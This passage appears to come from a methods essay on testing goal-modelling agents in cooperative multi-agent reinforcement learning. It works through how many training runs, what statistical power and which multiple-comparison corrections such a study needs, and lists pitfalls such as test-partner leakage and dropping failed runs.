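The most important test for the first view is a partner who pursues a known goal with a new strategy, because goal models are supposed to handle this case best. The five-pot kitchen also favours them, since the best response depends only on the partner's pot. If the true-goal agent did clearly better than the others here, but the goal-estimate agent did no better than the side-task and no-model agents, the claim that goal estimates make agents robust would be hard to defend.

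A success would be easier to dispute, because it would not show that goal models help when the partner's route also matters, as in a kitchen with a narrow corridor where the cooks must avoid each other. The researchers could repeat the study in such a kitchen before drawing a general conclusion.

The views can also be right about different parts of the results. A goal estimate might raise average performance when other agents use new strategies, yet still be easy for an adversary to manipulate. The choice between agents would then depend on how likely they are to meet a misleading partner.

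### How many training runs the study needs

Two runs of the same learning algorithm can produce very different agents, because they start from different random weights and see different episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups, with a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance separates the groups. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compare five runs each of two algorithms and get a p-value of 0.031, although the two performed equally well.

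The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. In their foraging game, Petran and Edelkamp found that the goal model gained 0.31 pieces of food in thick fog against a forager that the policy had not trained with. The standard deviation across three paired runs was also 0.31. The test statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{0.31}{0.31/\sqrt{3}}\approx1.7$$

With three pairs, $t$ has to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a very large gain. If the true gain and standard deviation were both 0.31, a study with three pairs would detect the gain only about 18% of the time.

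The usual target is 80%, which is called the *power* of the test. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gain worth detecting and $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of pairs is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When $s$ and $\Delta$ are equal, the formula gives 8 pairs. An exact calculation gives 10, because the researchers have to estimate $s$ from the same small sample.

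Finding out whether the gain differs between the narrow and varied populations takes more runs, since both gains are uncertain. If the two gains differ by 0.31 and each has a standard deviation of 0.31, the study needs about 17 repetitions per population. With six ego agents and two populations, that makes

$$17\times6\times2=204$$

training runs for the ego agents, plus the adversaries. The seventh agent would add another 34. A difference half as large would need about 64 repetitions per population, or 768 runs.

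These numbers depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three pairs, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.16 and almost 2. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread from a pilot of about ten runs before choosing the final number of runs. Even then, an estimate of 0.31 would be compatible with a true standard deviation of 0.57, and detecting a gain of 0.31 in one population would then take about 29 pairs rather than 10.

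The study also involves 60 tests, since it measures six differences between agents with five groups of test partners in two populations. If none of the agents differed, about three tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers should therefore name their main comparison in advance. A good choice is to compare the goal-estimate agent with the side-task agent when their partners have known goals and new strategies.

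For the other comparisons, the researchers can use a correction such as the Holm–Bonferroni method, as McKee and colleagues did. It applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Even with the 5% level divided by six, 17 repetitions would give the study about 85% power to detect a gain as large as its standard deviation.

Computing time should not prevent a study of this size. *JaxAHT* reports training 300 LIAM agents for 3 million steps each in a small foraging game. This took 126 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours using older software. At that speed, training all 204 ego agents for ten times as many steps would take less than a day, though the adversaries and a more complex game would add to this.

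### Common errors

The most damaging error is to let test partners influence training. This can happen indirectly, as it did with Petran and Edelkamp's goal model, whose early training games included an opponent that the policy had not trained against. The five-pot study must therefore keep all eight held-out partners out of the prediction networks' training data as well as the policy's.

Tuning can also expose an agent to the test partners. Researchers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the best. If they choose by scores with the test partners, the test no longer properly measures performance with unseen partners. *JaxAHT* avoids this by choosing settings with a third group of partners, used for neither training nor testing. For most methods, it tried 140 combinations of settings on each task. The five-pot study could reserve a fifth strategy for tuning,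 and should try the same number of combinations for each ego agent.

Another common problem is unequal memory, as in the earlier comparisons with memoryless agents. Giving every agent the same recurrent network avoids this problem, provided they all have enough training to learn to use it.

Researchers can also distort the results by leaving out failed runs. If four runs of an agent score 100 and a fifth scores zero, the average is 80, but dropping the failure raises it to 100. Keeping only the best run is worse. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so this practice favours the method whose scores vary most.

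Petran and Edelkamp openly excluded one collapsed run of their baseline, which made the goal model's lead look smaller. Steadier training may be one of the main benefits of a goal model, so the five-pot study should include every run in its main averages and report separately how often each kind of agent failed to learn.
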